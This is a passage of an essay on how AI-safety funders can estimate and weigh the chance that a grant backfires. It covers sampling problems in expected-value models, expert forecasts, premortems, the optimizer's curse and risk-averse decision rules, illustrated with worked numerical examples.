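Duffy's report contains a similar reversal. She modelled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects and counted their effects over the next 120 to 180 years. One fairly reliable project has a 90% chance of having an effect, and any effect has a 90% chance of being good. If it succeeds, it lowers existential risk by 5 to 15 basis points per billion dollars. Another project, a long shot, has a 20% chance of having an effect, and any effect has only a 55% chance of being good. If it succeeds, it lowers existential risk by 50 to 150 basis points per billion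 dollars.

If we take the middle of each range and ignore harm, the long shot scores 11 basis points per billion dollars and the reliable project about 8. Duffy's results, which include harm, put the reliable project slightly ahead, at 7.2 to 6.9. When she compares existential risk with other causes, she treats two options as competitive unless one is at least ten times as good, and by that standard both results are ties. Harm terms of this size are most likely to change the ranking of projects that were already fairly close.

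In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on this research, Clatterbuck (2024) argued that a project expected to lower risk by a huge amount can be worthwhile despite a decent chance of backfiring. With more realistic reductions, she said, the probability and consequences of backfire become extremely important. She cited surveys in which researchers estimated that an effective project lowers risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars.

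A larger benefit doesn't necessarily make a project's expected effect more likely to be positive, though. In Duffy's scenarios, the harm is a fraction of the benefit, so both grow together. But a larger benefit does help the project beat other uses of the money. Two of her projects each have a 20% chance of having an effect and a 45% chance that any effect is bad. One would lower risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points per billion dollars if it worked, for an expected reduction of 0.2. The other would lower it by 500 to 1,000, for an expected reduction of 55, but Duffy considers it implausible that anyone will find such a project soon.

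### Averages that change sign

Rethink Priorities' modellers had trouble calculating the average effect of existential risk projects when they counted the distant future. With 150,000 simulations, the average switched between positive and negative from one run to the next. It became stable only after billions of simulations. Rethink Priorities concluded that nobody could say much about what a single project would achieve, but not that its expected value was unknowable.

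This happened because successes were rare and the size of the future varied enormously between runs. The modellers let humanity spread through space in some runs, and a 1% difference in the rate of growth can change the population hugely over 50,000 years. One commenter guessed that a project might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. At those odds, a set of 150,000 runs would typically contain only one or two in which the project averted extinction, and about a fifth of such sets would contain none.

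Suppose only two of the 150,000 runs matter. In one, the project saves a future worth 1 million points, and in the other it destroys a future worth 1 billion. The average over all the runs is about −6,660 points. If the project had saved the larger future and destroyed the smaller one, the average would have been about +6,660. The average has the same sign as the most extreme run, so a project that backfires in a quarter of the cases that matter will have a negative average in about a quarter of all sets of runs.

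This is a sampling problem, and an evaluator can reduce it without running billions of simulations. The commenter suggested calculating the chance of averting or causing extinction separately and using all 150,000 runs to estimate the value of the future. When there are only three outcomes of known size, as in the table for projects A and B, an evaluator can get the exact average by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A fund would face the sampling problem mainly if it gave some runs astronomically large values.

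Rethink Priorities found that for less speculative projects, too, results too rare to fit on its charts could account for a large share of expected value. A similar problem can arise in the downside tail, the range of possible effects below zero. The training method from the first example had an expected effect of 12 points. Adding a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 points would reduce that to 2. An evaluator who considers only ordinary setbacks would miss this, but adding a vaguely imagined disaster could make almost any project look bad.

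The modellers drew each input independently, so a project was no more likely to backfire in a large future than in a small one. Their most worrying finding was that the expected value of existential risk work could turn out to be "massively negative" if projects were more likely to backfire in large futures.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely futures, a small one worth 10 points and a large one worth 1,000. A project has a 2% chance of saving whichever one is coming and, on average, a 1.5% chance of destroying it. If the chance of destroying it is the same in both futures, the project's expected effect is about +2.5 points. If the project can destroy only the large future, with a 3% chance of doing so if that future is coming, the average chance of harm is still 1.5%, but the expected effect is −4.9 points.

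Rethink Priorities had no reason to think that this correlation exists, and it suggested using the independent version until someone proposed a good reason. But a funder could run into a similar problem within a few years. The training method might be both most likely to backfire and most damaging if it does when companies are already close to transformative AI. Multiplying an average probability by an average size would then understate the expected harm. It would be better to estimate the harm separately for near and distant transformative AI and weight each result by how likely that case is.

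### Harm after the two-year cut-off

By default, Rethink Priorities' tool stopped counting effects after 1,000 years. One user thought this was far too short for someone who cares about the long-run future, but too long for a common-sense case based on the next few generations. The modellers called it a compromise and let users change it. A fund that counts only the first two years avoids extremely large numbers, but it can miss later harm, such as the third-year backlash in the earlier example.

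Funds make this more likely by picking the short-horizon proposals that look best over two years, because a project's harms may arrive later than its benefits.

Suppose a fund is choosing between a policy campaign and a tool for monitoring AI systems, with these expected effects in each year:

| Project | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | First two years | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
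| Campaign | +6 | +4 | −3 | −3 | −2 | 10 | 2 |
| Monitoring tool | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 8 |

The campaign scores much higher than the tool over two years but much lower over five. The two-year cut-off favours projects that do good early and harm later. It doesn't make every project look better than it is, since it also leaves out half of the tool's benefit.

The fund can correct for this by adding an estimate of the project's later effects to the two-year total. That estimate is −8 for the campaign and +4 for the tool. Nobody can know such figures precisely, but leaving them out is the same as assuming they are zero.

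Clatterbuck reported that how long the effects last was one of the strongest influences on the estimated value of lowering existential risk. For instance, a policy that Congress overturns after five years was worth much less than one that affects risk for a century. The same reasoning applies to harm, so a backlash that fades by the next election should count for less than a bad standard that stays in law for decades.

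A funder who expects transformative AI soon might reply that the later years may never come, or that today's policies may no longer matter by then. The funder can account for this by weighting each year by the chance that today's policies still matter. If that chance falls by a fifth every year, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, and the campaign is worth 4.9 points and the tool 5.8. If the chance halves every year, the campaign is worth about 6.8 points and the tool 3.7. The two are worth the same if the chance falls by roughly a quarter every year.

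These weights suit harms such as a political backlash, which matter less if transformative AI arrives first, but not the harm a project does by making transformative AI arrive sooner or in a more dangerous form. The fund should count that harm in full, even if transformative AI arrives after the two years end.

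## Where the probability of harm comes from

A break-even point is the highest probability of harm a funder can accept in a project. The funder still has to estimate the actual probability, and the quickest way is to ask someone who knows the field.

### Asking an expert

Other writers on backfire often quote Karnofsky's opinion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether anyone could be 60% confident that a well-defined AI project would do good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49", though still slightly better than even. He said that people overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that the odds get closer to even as they learn about more considerations. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* turns this into a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, which is more exact than anything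 he said.

Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", but a good argument could easily change his mind. Neither man offered a calculation, so these are only informed opinions.

They also answer different questions. Schmied was judging the whole field to date, while Karnofsky was talking about a person choosing one project to improve the next several billion years. Over that span, he said, even handing out bed nets comes very close to 50/50. Wiblin narrowed the question to how the work would look in 20 to 50 years and put interpretability, alignment and security at about 60/40. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that such odds are more reasonable for a smaller scope.

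If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, a project with a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing harm has an expected effect of 0.2 times the benefit (0.6 − 0.4). At 51/49, the expected effect is 0.02 times the benefit, a tenth as much.

Wiblin also thought that most of this work would probably make no difference, so his 60/40 applies only to the cases where it does. If a project has a 97.3% chance of no effect, as in Rethink Priorities' placeholder, odds of 51 to 49 imply about a 1.3% chance of harm. A funder who entered 49% would overstate that chance by a factor of nearly 40.

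A grantmaker who asks experts for a probability of harm has to specify the period, the comparison and the smallest effect that counts. For example, the grantmaker might ask, "If we fund this project, what is the chance that by the end of 2031 it will have done at least 1 point of net harm, compared with not funding it?" It helps if experts write down their answers before they hear each other's. Averaging ten answers then reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it doesn't remove a mistake that all ten experts share, which is a risk in a small field where people read much the same arguments.

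### Why a verdict on the field says little about one grant

The probability that a field does harm can be very different from the probability that a project in it does, so Schmied's 60% doesn't mean that every proposal has a 40% probability of harm. If 98 of a field's 100 projects did 1 point of good each and the other two did 60 points of harm each, the field's total would be −22, even though only 2% of its projects did harm. And if both harmful projects were early investments in AI companies, they would be very little evidence about whether a course for officials would do harm.

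A group of projects can be much more likely to do net good than any one of them alone. Suppose 10,000 projects with independent results each have a 51% chance of doing 1 point of good and a 49% chance of doing 1 point of harm. The total is about 98% likely to be positive. Karnofsky relies on the same arithmetic when he agrees that doubling all safety work would help.

### Looking at similar projects

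A funder can look up how often comparable projects have done harm, rather than ask for an opinion. Forecasters call these projects a reference class. AI safety grants rarely come with a control group, so the best-measured cases are in other fields.

Scared Straight programmes take teenagers in trouble, or at risk of it, to visit a prison and meet inmates, in the hope that seeing prison life will put them off crime. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022), in *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, reviewed nine American trials from 1967 to 1992 with 946 participants, almost all of them male. Pooling the seven trials with usable official records of offending, they estimated that the visits multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36).

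If 40% of similar teenagers would offend without a visit, the visit would raise this to about 53%, or between 44% and 61% using the ends of the interval. The result held up when the reviewers dropped a trial with inadequate randomisation, a trial that lost many participants, or both, though dropping only the first put the lower end of the interval at just 1.03.

So a programme with a sensible-sounding rationale can do harm, and its organisers may not be able to tell without a comparison group. But a funder can't use Scared Straight to estimate how often programmes backfire, because it is famous for having backfired. Estimating that rate requires counting the programmes that worked as well. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) took that broader approach, looking for harmful effects across a set of systematic reviews of crime prevention.

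Any count of programmes that trials found harmful would need adjusting. If 100 programmes had no effect, two or three trials would probably still show statistically significant harm by chance. Small trials also miss real harm, and the Scared Straight trials averaged only about 105 participants each.

Harm rates from crime prevention transfer best to AI safety grants that work in a similar way. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and later compare those it accepted with those it turned away. A policy campaign happens once, and any harm it does falls mostly on people who never took part. I would not apply a harm rate from prison visits to a published training method, because the danger there comes from what AI companies do with the method.

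Even with good data, the estimated probability of harm depends on which past projects a grantmaker uses for comparison. Suppose that 2 of 100 published alignment methods did net harm, and that both were among the 10 that companies adopted. The rate of harm is then 2% for published methods and 20% for adopted ones. Adoption may also be the reason to fund a method, and a grantmaker who assumes it when estimating the benefit has to use the 20% rate when estimating the harm.

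### Imagining the backfire in advance

People who like a project may not look hard for ways it could go wrong, and those with doubts may keep them to themselves. The psychologist Gary Klein described a remedy, the premortem, in Harvard Business Review (2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and they take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. The project manager then uses the list to improve the plan.

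Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that participants in the 1989 experiment behind this claim gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. He calls the literature thin and describes two later tests. In one, 178 university students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident.

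The other test, Gallop and Bischoff (2016), is more encouraging. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real case, so a panel could check which teams spotted the serious problems that the original planners had missed. Teams that used a premortem were better at spotting these problems than teams that brainstormed. They also found more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible.

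For a grant, the instruction should be to imagine that it is two years later and the world is worse off than it would have been without the grant. People told only that a project failed will mostly explain why it achieved nothing.

A premortem lists routes to harm, but turning that list into a probability is risky. Suppose a team finds 10 independent routes and gives each a 2% chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 18%. If a better exercise finds three more routes with the same chance, the figure rises to about 23%, although the project hasn't changed. Some of those routes would also do too little harm to make the project harmful overall. It is safer to estimate the total probability first and then ask whether anything on the list is surprising enough to change it.

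### Why top-ranked proposals disappoint

Even if a fund's estimates are right on average, the estimates for the projects it picks will tend to be too high. A proposal can reach the top of a ranking because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, and usually both reasons contribute. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85.

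The same thing happens with harm. An evaluator who overlooks a likely backlash will score a campaign too high, so projects with overlooked harms are more common among grant winners than among applicants.

Suppose the true values of a fund's proposals follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's errors also follow a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. One project scores 3, which puts it in roughly the top tenth. Smith and Winkler's correction pulls the score towards the mean:

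weight on the score = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2

expected value = 0.2 + 0.2 × (3 − 0.2) = 0.76

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.89, so zero is 0.85 standard deviations below the expected value, and there is about a 20% chance that the project's true value is negative. Taking the score at face value, as 3 with a standard deviation of 2, would give a 7% chance. The score is still useful, since a proposal picked at random would have a 42% chance of being negative.

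The size of the errors makes a big difference to a project that scores 3:

| Standard deviation of errors | Weight on the score | Expected value | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.60 | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.76 | 20% |
| 4 | 6% | 0.36 | 35% |

Opinions about the field affect the probability of harm through the mean. A mean of 0.2 implies that about 58% of proposals are good on balance. If a pessimist lowers the mean to 0.025, which implies 51%, the project's probability of harm rises only from 20% to 24%. A fund in this position would gain more from halving its errors than from resolving the disagreement about the field.

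If every estimate is equally noisy, the top-ranked project is still the best choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that choosing it can be sound even though the naive estimate of its value is too optimistic. The ranking goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half were speculative, with errors four times as large as the others'. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and picking it was usually a mistake. Picking the best-looking of the well-studied charities instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

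A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried about this in comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers. The same problem could arise within AI safety if a fund's estimates for new training methods are much rougher than those for short courses.

The correction is easy here because the example gives the spreads. A real funder never sees the true values or the errors, as titotal points out, and has to guess both. If the errors are correlated, perhaps because one wrong assumption about timelines raises every score, the curse is weaker and the formula corrects too much. If true values have a long downside tail, assuming a bell curve makes disasters look rarer than they are.

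### Sending the proposal to an outsider

The fund can reduce the errors by having someone who didn't pick the project review it. Suppose it sends the project that scored 3 to a second reviewer who is just as error-prone but makes independent mistakes. The second reviewer will score it 0.76 on average, so a lower score isn't evidence that the reviewer is harsh. If the second reviewer also gives it a 3, the probability of harm falls from 20% to about 8%. If the second reviewer shares all the first evaluator's mistakes, the probability stays at 20% after a second 3.

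The charity evaluator GiveWell invited outside criticism of its method, and an essay arguing that its rankings suffer from the optimiser's curse won a $20,000 prize. According to titotal, GiveWell replied that it was concerned about the curse but that its scrutiny of each programme already reduces the problem, and it makes no explicit correction. It does discount weak evidence in other ways, such as multiplying the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal isn't fully convinced, because checking programmes one at a time doesn't account for the effect of choosing among them. But titotal warns that adding a full correction on top of the 0.13 would partly correct for the same problem twice.

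The critics found a plausible bias, but there was no agreed figure for its size. I suspect outside review of AI safety grants would usually have the same result. An outsider is well placed to notice a route to harm that an estimate omits, but may not have seen the confidential plans that would show how likely it is. A reviewer who gets paid or praised for finding faults may also exaggerate them.

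### Is the number arbitrary?

Anthony DiGiovanni raises a more basic objection in *Quotes*. He doubts that anyone can say whether a project's expected effect is positive or negative "without making an arbitrary call", because several ways of allowing for effects that nobody has thought of yet may seem equally reasonable.

Suppose a funder finds every probability of harm from 5% to 40% equally defensible for the training method, with its expected benefit of 20 points and possible harm of 80. The method's expected effect then ranges from −12 to +16, while the course for officials is worth 10. On DiGiovanni's view, a funder who cares impartially about all consequences has no reason to prefer either. One extra point of benefit would break a tie, but here it only moves the range to between −11 and +17, which still includes 10.

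The usual reply is that the fund still has to decide how to spend its $200,000, and that leaving out the probability of harm has the same effect as setting it to zero. The method and the course tie when the method's probability of harm is 12.5%, so the fund acts as if the probability were lower than that if it funds the method, and higher if it funds the course.

DiGiovanni accepts that people have to choose, but denies that this gives them an impartial reason for their choice. I think he is right. A funder can't avoid acting on a number, but that doesn't make the number any good. Some critics answer that a best guess only has to be slightly better than chance to be worth following. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has evidence of even that much skill at guessing the total effect on the whole future. The argument is far from settled. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) opened an essay competition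 for responses to it, with $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry.

The objection is weaker for a funder who cares mainly about the next few decades, because experience provides some evidence about effects on that scale. It still applies to a funder who chooses projects by their two-year results but wants those results only for the sake of the far future.

The fund can ask experts whether the method's probability of harm is below 12.5%, which is all it needs to know to rank the method above the course. Experts may agree that it is, even if they can't say whether the probability is 5% or 10%. If their range runs from 5% to 40%, the fund has to decide on other grounds.

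## Giving harm more weight than an equal benefit

In the calculations so far, 10 points of good cancel 10 points of harm. A more cautious funder may think that making the world worse is more serious than failing to improve it by the same amount. EA Funds seems to lean this way, while Longview, which is risk-neutral, presumably does not.

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* introduces a series of reports on alternatives to maximising expected value. It cites Karnofsky, who warned that "maximization is perilous" and advised against gambles that could do serious harm.

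### Three kinds of caution

The series distinguishes three attitudes that people call risk aversion. The first is a desire to avoid the worst outcomes above all, such as AI wiping out humanity. Someone with this attitude gives bad futures extra weight whoever causes them, and may well favour a project that is unlikely to succeed but could prevent such a future.

Another funder may mainly want its own grant to make a positive difference, and dislike the risk that the grant will achieve nothing or do harm. Rethink Priorities calls this difference-making risk aversion. The funder compares each outcome with what would have happened without the grant, so a catastrophe that the grant neither caused nor prevented counts as zero.

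Ambiguity aversion is a distrust of probabilities that rest on little evidence. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must draw to win.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe a formula for this attitude:

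score = (1 − α) × highest expected effect + α × lowest expected effect

The funder chooses α, the weight on the worst case, from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 means the funder is averse to ambiguity. If the training method's expected effect could be anywhere from −12 to +16, as in the earlier example, the method scores −5 when α is 0.75. It beats the course's 10 points only if α is below about 0.21, which is an unlikely choice for a cautious funder. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours the course, as long as the estimate for the course is more reliable.

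### The risk-weighted formula

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a way of scoring gambles called risk-weighted expected utility, which Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out in full. List the possible outcomes from worst to best and start with the value of the worst. Then add each improvement, multiplied by a weight on the probability of doing at least that well:

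score = x₁ + r(p₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, x₂ the next worst, and p₂ the probability of getting x₂ or better. The function r describes the funder's attitude. It never falls as p rises, and it leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. If r(p) = p, the score is the expected value. Buchak's usual example of a cautious attitude is r(p) = p², which shrinks every probability between 0 and 1.

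In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck applies the formula to a coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. The expected value is $50. The formula starts with the worse outcome, −$100, and adds the $300 difference between the outcomes multiplied by the square of the probability of heads. The score is −$100 + 0.5² × $300 = −$25, so someone with this attitude would refuse the bet. Squaring the probability gives the same score as tossing the coin twice, keeping only the worse result, and averaging over many such pairs of tosses.

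Buchak's formula can score the whole state of the world. Clatterbuck and Duffy adapted it to score only the difference that a grant makes. The placeholder values for the AI megaproject, discussed earlier, gave a 0.81% chance of −0.3, a 97.3% chance of 0 and a 1.89% chance of +1. The chance of doing no harm is therefore 99.19%, and the two scores are:

- with r(p) = p: −0.3 + (0.9919 × 0.3) + (0.0189 × 1) = +0.0165
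- with r(p) = p²: −0.3 + (0.9919² × 0.3) + (0.0189² × 1) = −0.0045

Even if two funders agree on every fact about the project, the one who squares the probabilities would turn it down, and the one who doesn't would see some value in it.

Extra weight on the harm explains only a small part of the change. Squaring doubles the harm's contribution, from −0.0024 to −0.0048, but it cuts the benefit's contribution by 98%, from 0.0189 to 0.0004. The formula mostly penalises the project for being unlikely to succeed, so it poorly suits hits-based funders who worry only about harm.

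Those funders could multiply losses by a fixed number. If the fund counts each point of harm twice, the megaproject still scores +0.014, and its score turns negative only if the multiplier exceeds 7.8. The training method is much more sensitive to the multiplier, because its expected harm of 8 points is large relative to its expected benefit of 20. A multiplier of 1.25 gives it the same score as the course, and anything above 2.5 makes its score negative.

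Whether the formula scores the world or the grant can also reverse its advice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, in which case the world is worth 0 points instead of 100. A training programme would add 1 point either way. An emergency shutdown system would add 9 points if AI is dangerous and nothing otherwise. With r(p) = p², the results are:

| Grant | Expected effect | Score for the grant's own difference | Rise in the score for the world |
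|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shutdown system | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.71 |

A funder trying to avoid the worst future picks the shutdown system, while one worried about wasting its own grant picks the training programme by a wide margin.

### Results for existential-risk projects

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy applied several of these rules to hypothetical projects. The riskier of the two existential-risk projects has a higher expected value than the more conservative one, but it is less likely to have any effect, and that effect is less certain to be good. She scored each project twice, once assuming that its effects last 100 to 1,000 years and once assuming 10,000 to 100,000 years.

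Duffy measures a funder's caution by asking how likely a gamble to save 1,000 people must be to succeed before the funder prefers it to saving 10 people for certain. Someone who maximises expected value needs a 1% chance. Duffy's moderate setting requires 5%, and squaring probabilities requires 10%. Squaring gives the worse half of outcomes three times the weight of the better half, while Buchak thinks five times is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

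The table shows some of Duffy's results as powers of ten per $1,000 spent. A 3 means at least 1,000 units of value, and a negative number means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Own difference, 5% setting | Change in risk, high ambiguity aversion | Worst states of the world, moderate setting |
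|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, longer effects | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative, longer effects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Every project fails at the 5% setting, and Duffy found that they all fail even at 3%. Both versions of the risky project also failed under a moderate setting of a rule that weights harms by their size.

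The conservative project does badly in one column and well in the next because the columns use different definitions of making a difference. Under the 5% setting, a project makes a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, which is very unlikely for any single project. In the next column, a project makes a difference if it lowers the probability of catastrophe, even if none was coming. A funder who counts a small reduction in risk as making a difference can be quite averse to ambiguity and still support the conservative project.

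Duffy based many of her inputs on guesses and modelled one small donation at a single point in time. She also left out indirect effects, so her harm terms don't cover most of the ways a safety project might speed up AI. Her results show how much the choice of risk attitude can matter, but a fund can't use them to work out how a particular AI safety grant would score. Rethink Priorities (2026) has since included risk attitudes in the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund.

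### Responsibility and model error

Many people believe causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, a fund that pays for the training method shares responsibility if AI companies use the method to build dangerous systems, while a fund that declines has at most missed a chance to help.

If that is right, it justifies giving losses extra weight but doesn't determine how much. It also doesn't justify marking a grant down because it may achieve nothing, since a useless grant does harm only by taking money from better uses. Someone who accepts this argument should therefore prefer the loss multiplier to squared probabilities.

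Buchak separately argues for caution when a decision affects other people. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. If you don't know how the person feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Likewise, the people who would suffer from a reckless AI grant haven't told the funder how much risk they would accept.

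But those people would suffer just as much from a disaster that the funder could have prevented. Buchak's argument supports caution about what happens to them, and that caution may favour a bold grant. The argument doesn't support giving special weight to harm that the funder causes.

Mogensen doubts that respect for other people's caution can guide decisions about the distant future. In one of his examples, a funder can either give two people 5 points of welfare each or toss a coin to give one of them 11 and the other 0. The toss raises the total from 10 to 11 however the coin lands. But if each person, out of caution, squares the one-half probability of getting the 11, each values the toss at only a quarter of 11, or 2.75. A funder who adds up their valuations will therefore reject a guaranteed gain in total welfare. Mogensen argues that there is no known acceptable way to extend this kind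 of respect to choices that affect how many people will exist.

Model error is a more practical reason for caution, because estimates may leave out more harm than benefit. If a fund tends to estimate the probability of harm at half its true value, counting losses double corrects the mistake. The training method's estimated 10% chance of harm should then have been 20%, and its expected effect is 4 points whether the fund corrects the probability or counts the loss double.

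The correction is only as accurate as the guess about the error. If a premortem and an outside review have already raised the method's probability of harm to 20%, doubling the loss as well gives −12 and corrects for the same error twice. Model error is a reason to improve the estimate, or to adjust it if the fund can't improve it. The adjustment should shrink as the estimates get better. A moral objection to causing harm would remain even if the fund knew the probabilities exactly.

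### The world or the funder's record

Greaves and her colleagues object to caution about one's own difference because it can lead a donor to choose a worse prospect for the world. Here is their main example, with a number filled in. A fair coin determines how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 0 |
| Grant A | 20 | 10 |
| Grant B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose that without a grant, the world would be at 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Grant A adds 10 points either way, while grant B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A funder who squares probabilities scores A at 10 and B at 5.25, so it chooses A. But A leaves the world at 20 on heads and 10 on tails, while B leaves it at 10 on heads and 21 on tails. B is therefore at least as likely as A to reach any given level and more likely to reach 21, which decision theorists call stochastic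 dominance. Someone who cared only about how good the world is would have to choose B.

The example depends on B helping when the world would otherwise be at its worst. If B's success depended on a second, independent coin flip, B could leave the world at 0, and a cautious person might reasonably prefer A. But safety grants often resemble the original case, since a shutdown system is most useful when AI turns out to be dangerous.

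Caution can also backfire when several funders each apply it separately. Greaves and colleagues show this with two donors whose risky options always have opposite results. In a version with grants, two funders are each considering a different policy group, and the two groups are allied with rival political parties. The group whose party wins the next election will do 5 points of good, and the other will provoke a backlash and do 1 point of harm. Each funder could instead support a neutral group that does 1.5 points of good whoever wins.

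With squared probabilities, a partisan group scores −1 + (0.25 × 6) = 0.5, so both funders choose neutral groups, for a total of 3 points. Neither does any harm, but if each had backed a different partisan group, the total would have been 4 points for certain. Ambiguity aversion can cause the same problem. Two people betting on opposite colours might both avoid the urn with unknown proportions, even if it paid more and exactly one of them was sure to win.

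These arguments don't rule out caution. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that it is immoral to care about the difference one makes oneself, only that doing so in this way is not pure benevolence, and they concede that their argument about several donors isn't conclusive. A funder that thinks it has a special duty not to cause harm can accept a somewhat worse world in order to keep that duty, but a funder that claims only to want the most good can't use this defence. Greaves and colleagues suggest that many donors really want their own lives to be meaningful, which would be a poor basis for deciding how to spend other people's donations.

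*Better difference-making views* proposes repairs, including one that no longer measures harm against a default of doing nothing. This change suits a fund that will spend its money on another grant if it rejects this one.

The two funders in the election example could also avoid their mistake by applying their caution to their combined results. Greaves and colleagues ask why they should then include only each other and not everyone, which would lead back to caring about the world as a whole. A single fund can at least judge all its own grants together. Suppose it has 100 proposals, each with a 60% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 points of harm. Squaring probabilities gives each a score of −2.8, so a fund that judges them one at a time rejects them all. If their results are independent, funding all 100 has an expected effect of +200 and only about a 2% chance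 of doing net harm, and the whole set scores about +145 even with squared probabilities. If they would all succeed or fail together, the expected effect is still +200, but there is a 40% chance of doing 1,000 points of harm, and the set scores −280.

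## Testing a ranking under several worldviews

Grants tend to succeed or fail together when they depend on the same belief, such as that stricter regulation makes advanced AI safer. Before spending any money, a fund can check for this problem by scoring its proposals under several worldviews (sets of beliefs and values that might each be right) and seeing whether the same proposals rank highest each time.

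### Beliefs that change the sign

The value of a slow project depends heavily on how soon transformative AI will arrive. A fellowship that takes experienced safety researchers away from their work for two years of retraining could do a lot of good over the following decade. But if transformative AI arrives during the fellowship, those researchers will be away when their help is most needed.

For modest technical fixes, the difficulty of alignment often matters more. If alignment is easy, a fix that makes models better behaved may be most of what is needed. If alignment is hard, the same fix may produce models that only seem safe, and companies may release them with more confidence.

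People also disagree about whether faster AI progress is bad. In the earlier example, the training method's total effect changed from −80 to +120 when the funder counted the speed-up as mildly good. Another disagreement is about how dangerous it is to concentrate power. A licensing law for companies that train the largest models would probably leave fewer such companies, which is good if the main danger is a careless developer and bad if the main danger is a small group with too much control.

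Whether regulation helps is a separate question from whether a campaign for it will succeed. If a campaign's goal is harmful, funding it is worse when the campaign is likely to win.

These beliefs also interact. Delaying the largest training runs by a year is valuable if alignment is hard and researchers can use the time. If alignment is easy, the delay mostly postpones the benefits of AI, and if developers in another country keep going, it may also let them take the lead. Five yes-or-no beliefs make 32 combinations. Few funds will score every proposal 32 times, so they have to group beliefs that tend to go together.

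A quicker test varies one belief at a time. Suppose a licensing campaign is worth +6 points if regulation helps and −4 if it doesn't. Its expected effect is zero when the chance that regulation helps is 40% (0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4). The fund then only has to decide whether it thinks the chance is above 40%.

### Open Philanthropy's search for policy goals

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, describes a search for "intermediate goals", changes that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. The funder had no concrete list of these goals because its views on how they would affect the outcome were still changing a lot.

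Open Philanthropy was unsure whether achieving some goals would be good or bad in the long run, as well as whether anyone could achieve them. It called the first doubt "sign uncertainty" and had met it more often in AI governance than in technical alignment research. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase the risk by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Speeding up AI might make politics less zero-sum through faster economic growth, but it would leave less time to develop and test solutions.

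Open Philanthropy gave an example of two $1 million grants that each have a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. If one of them also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected net benefit falls from 40 units to 20, which may put it below the funder's minimum. Open Philanthropy described this as ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

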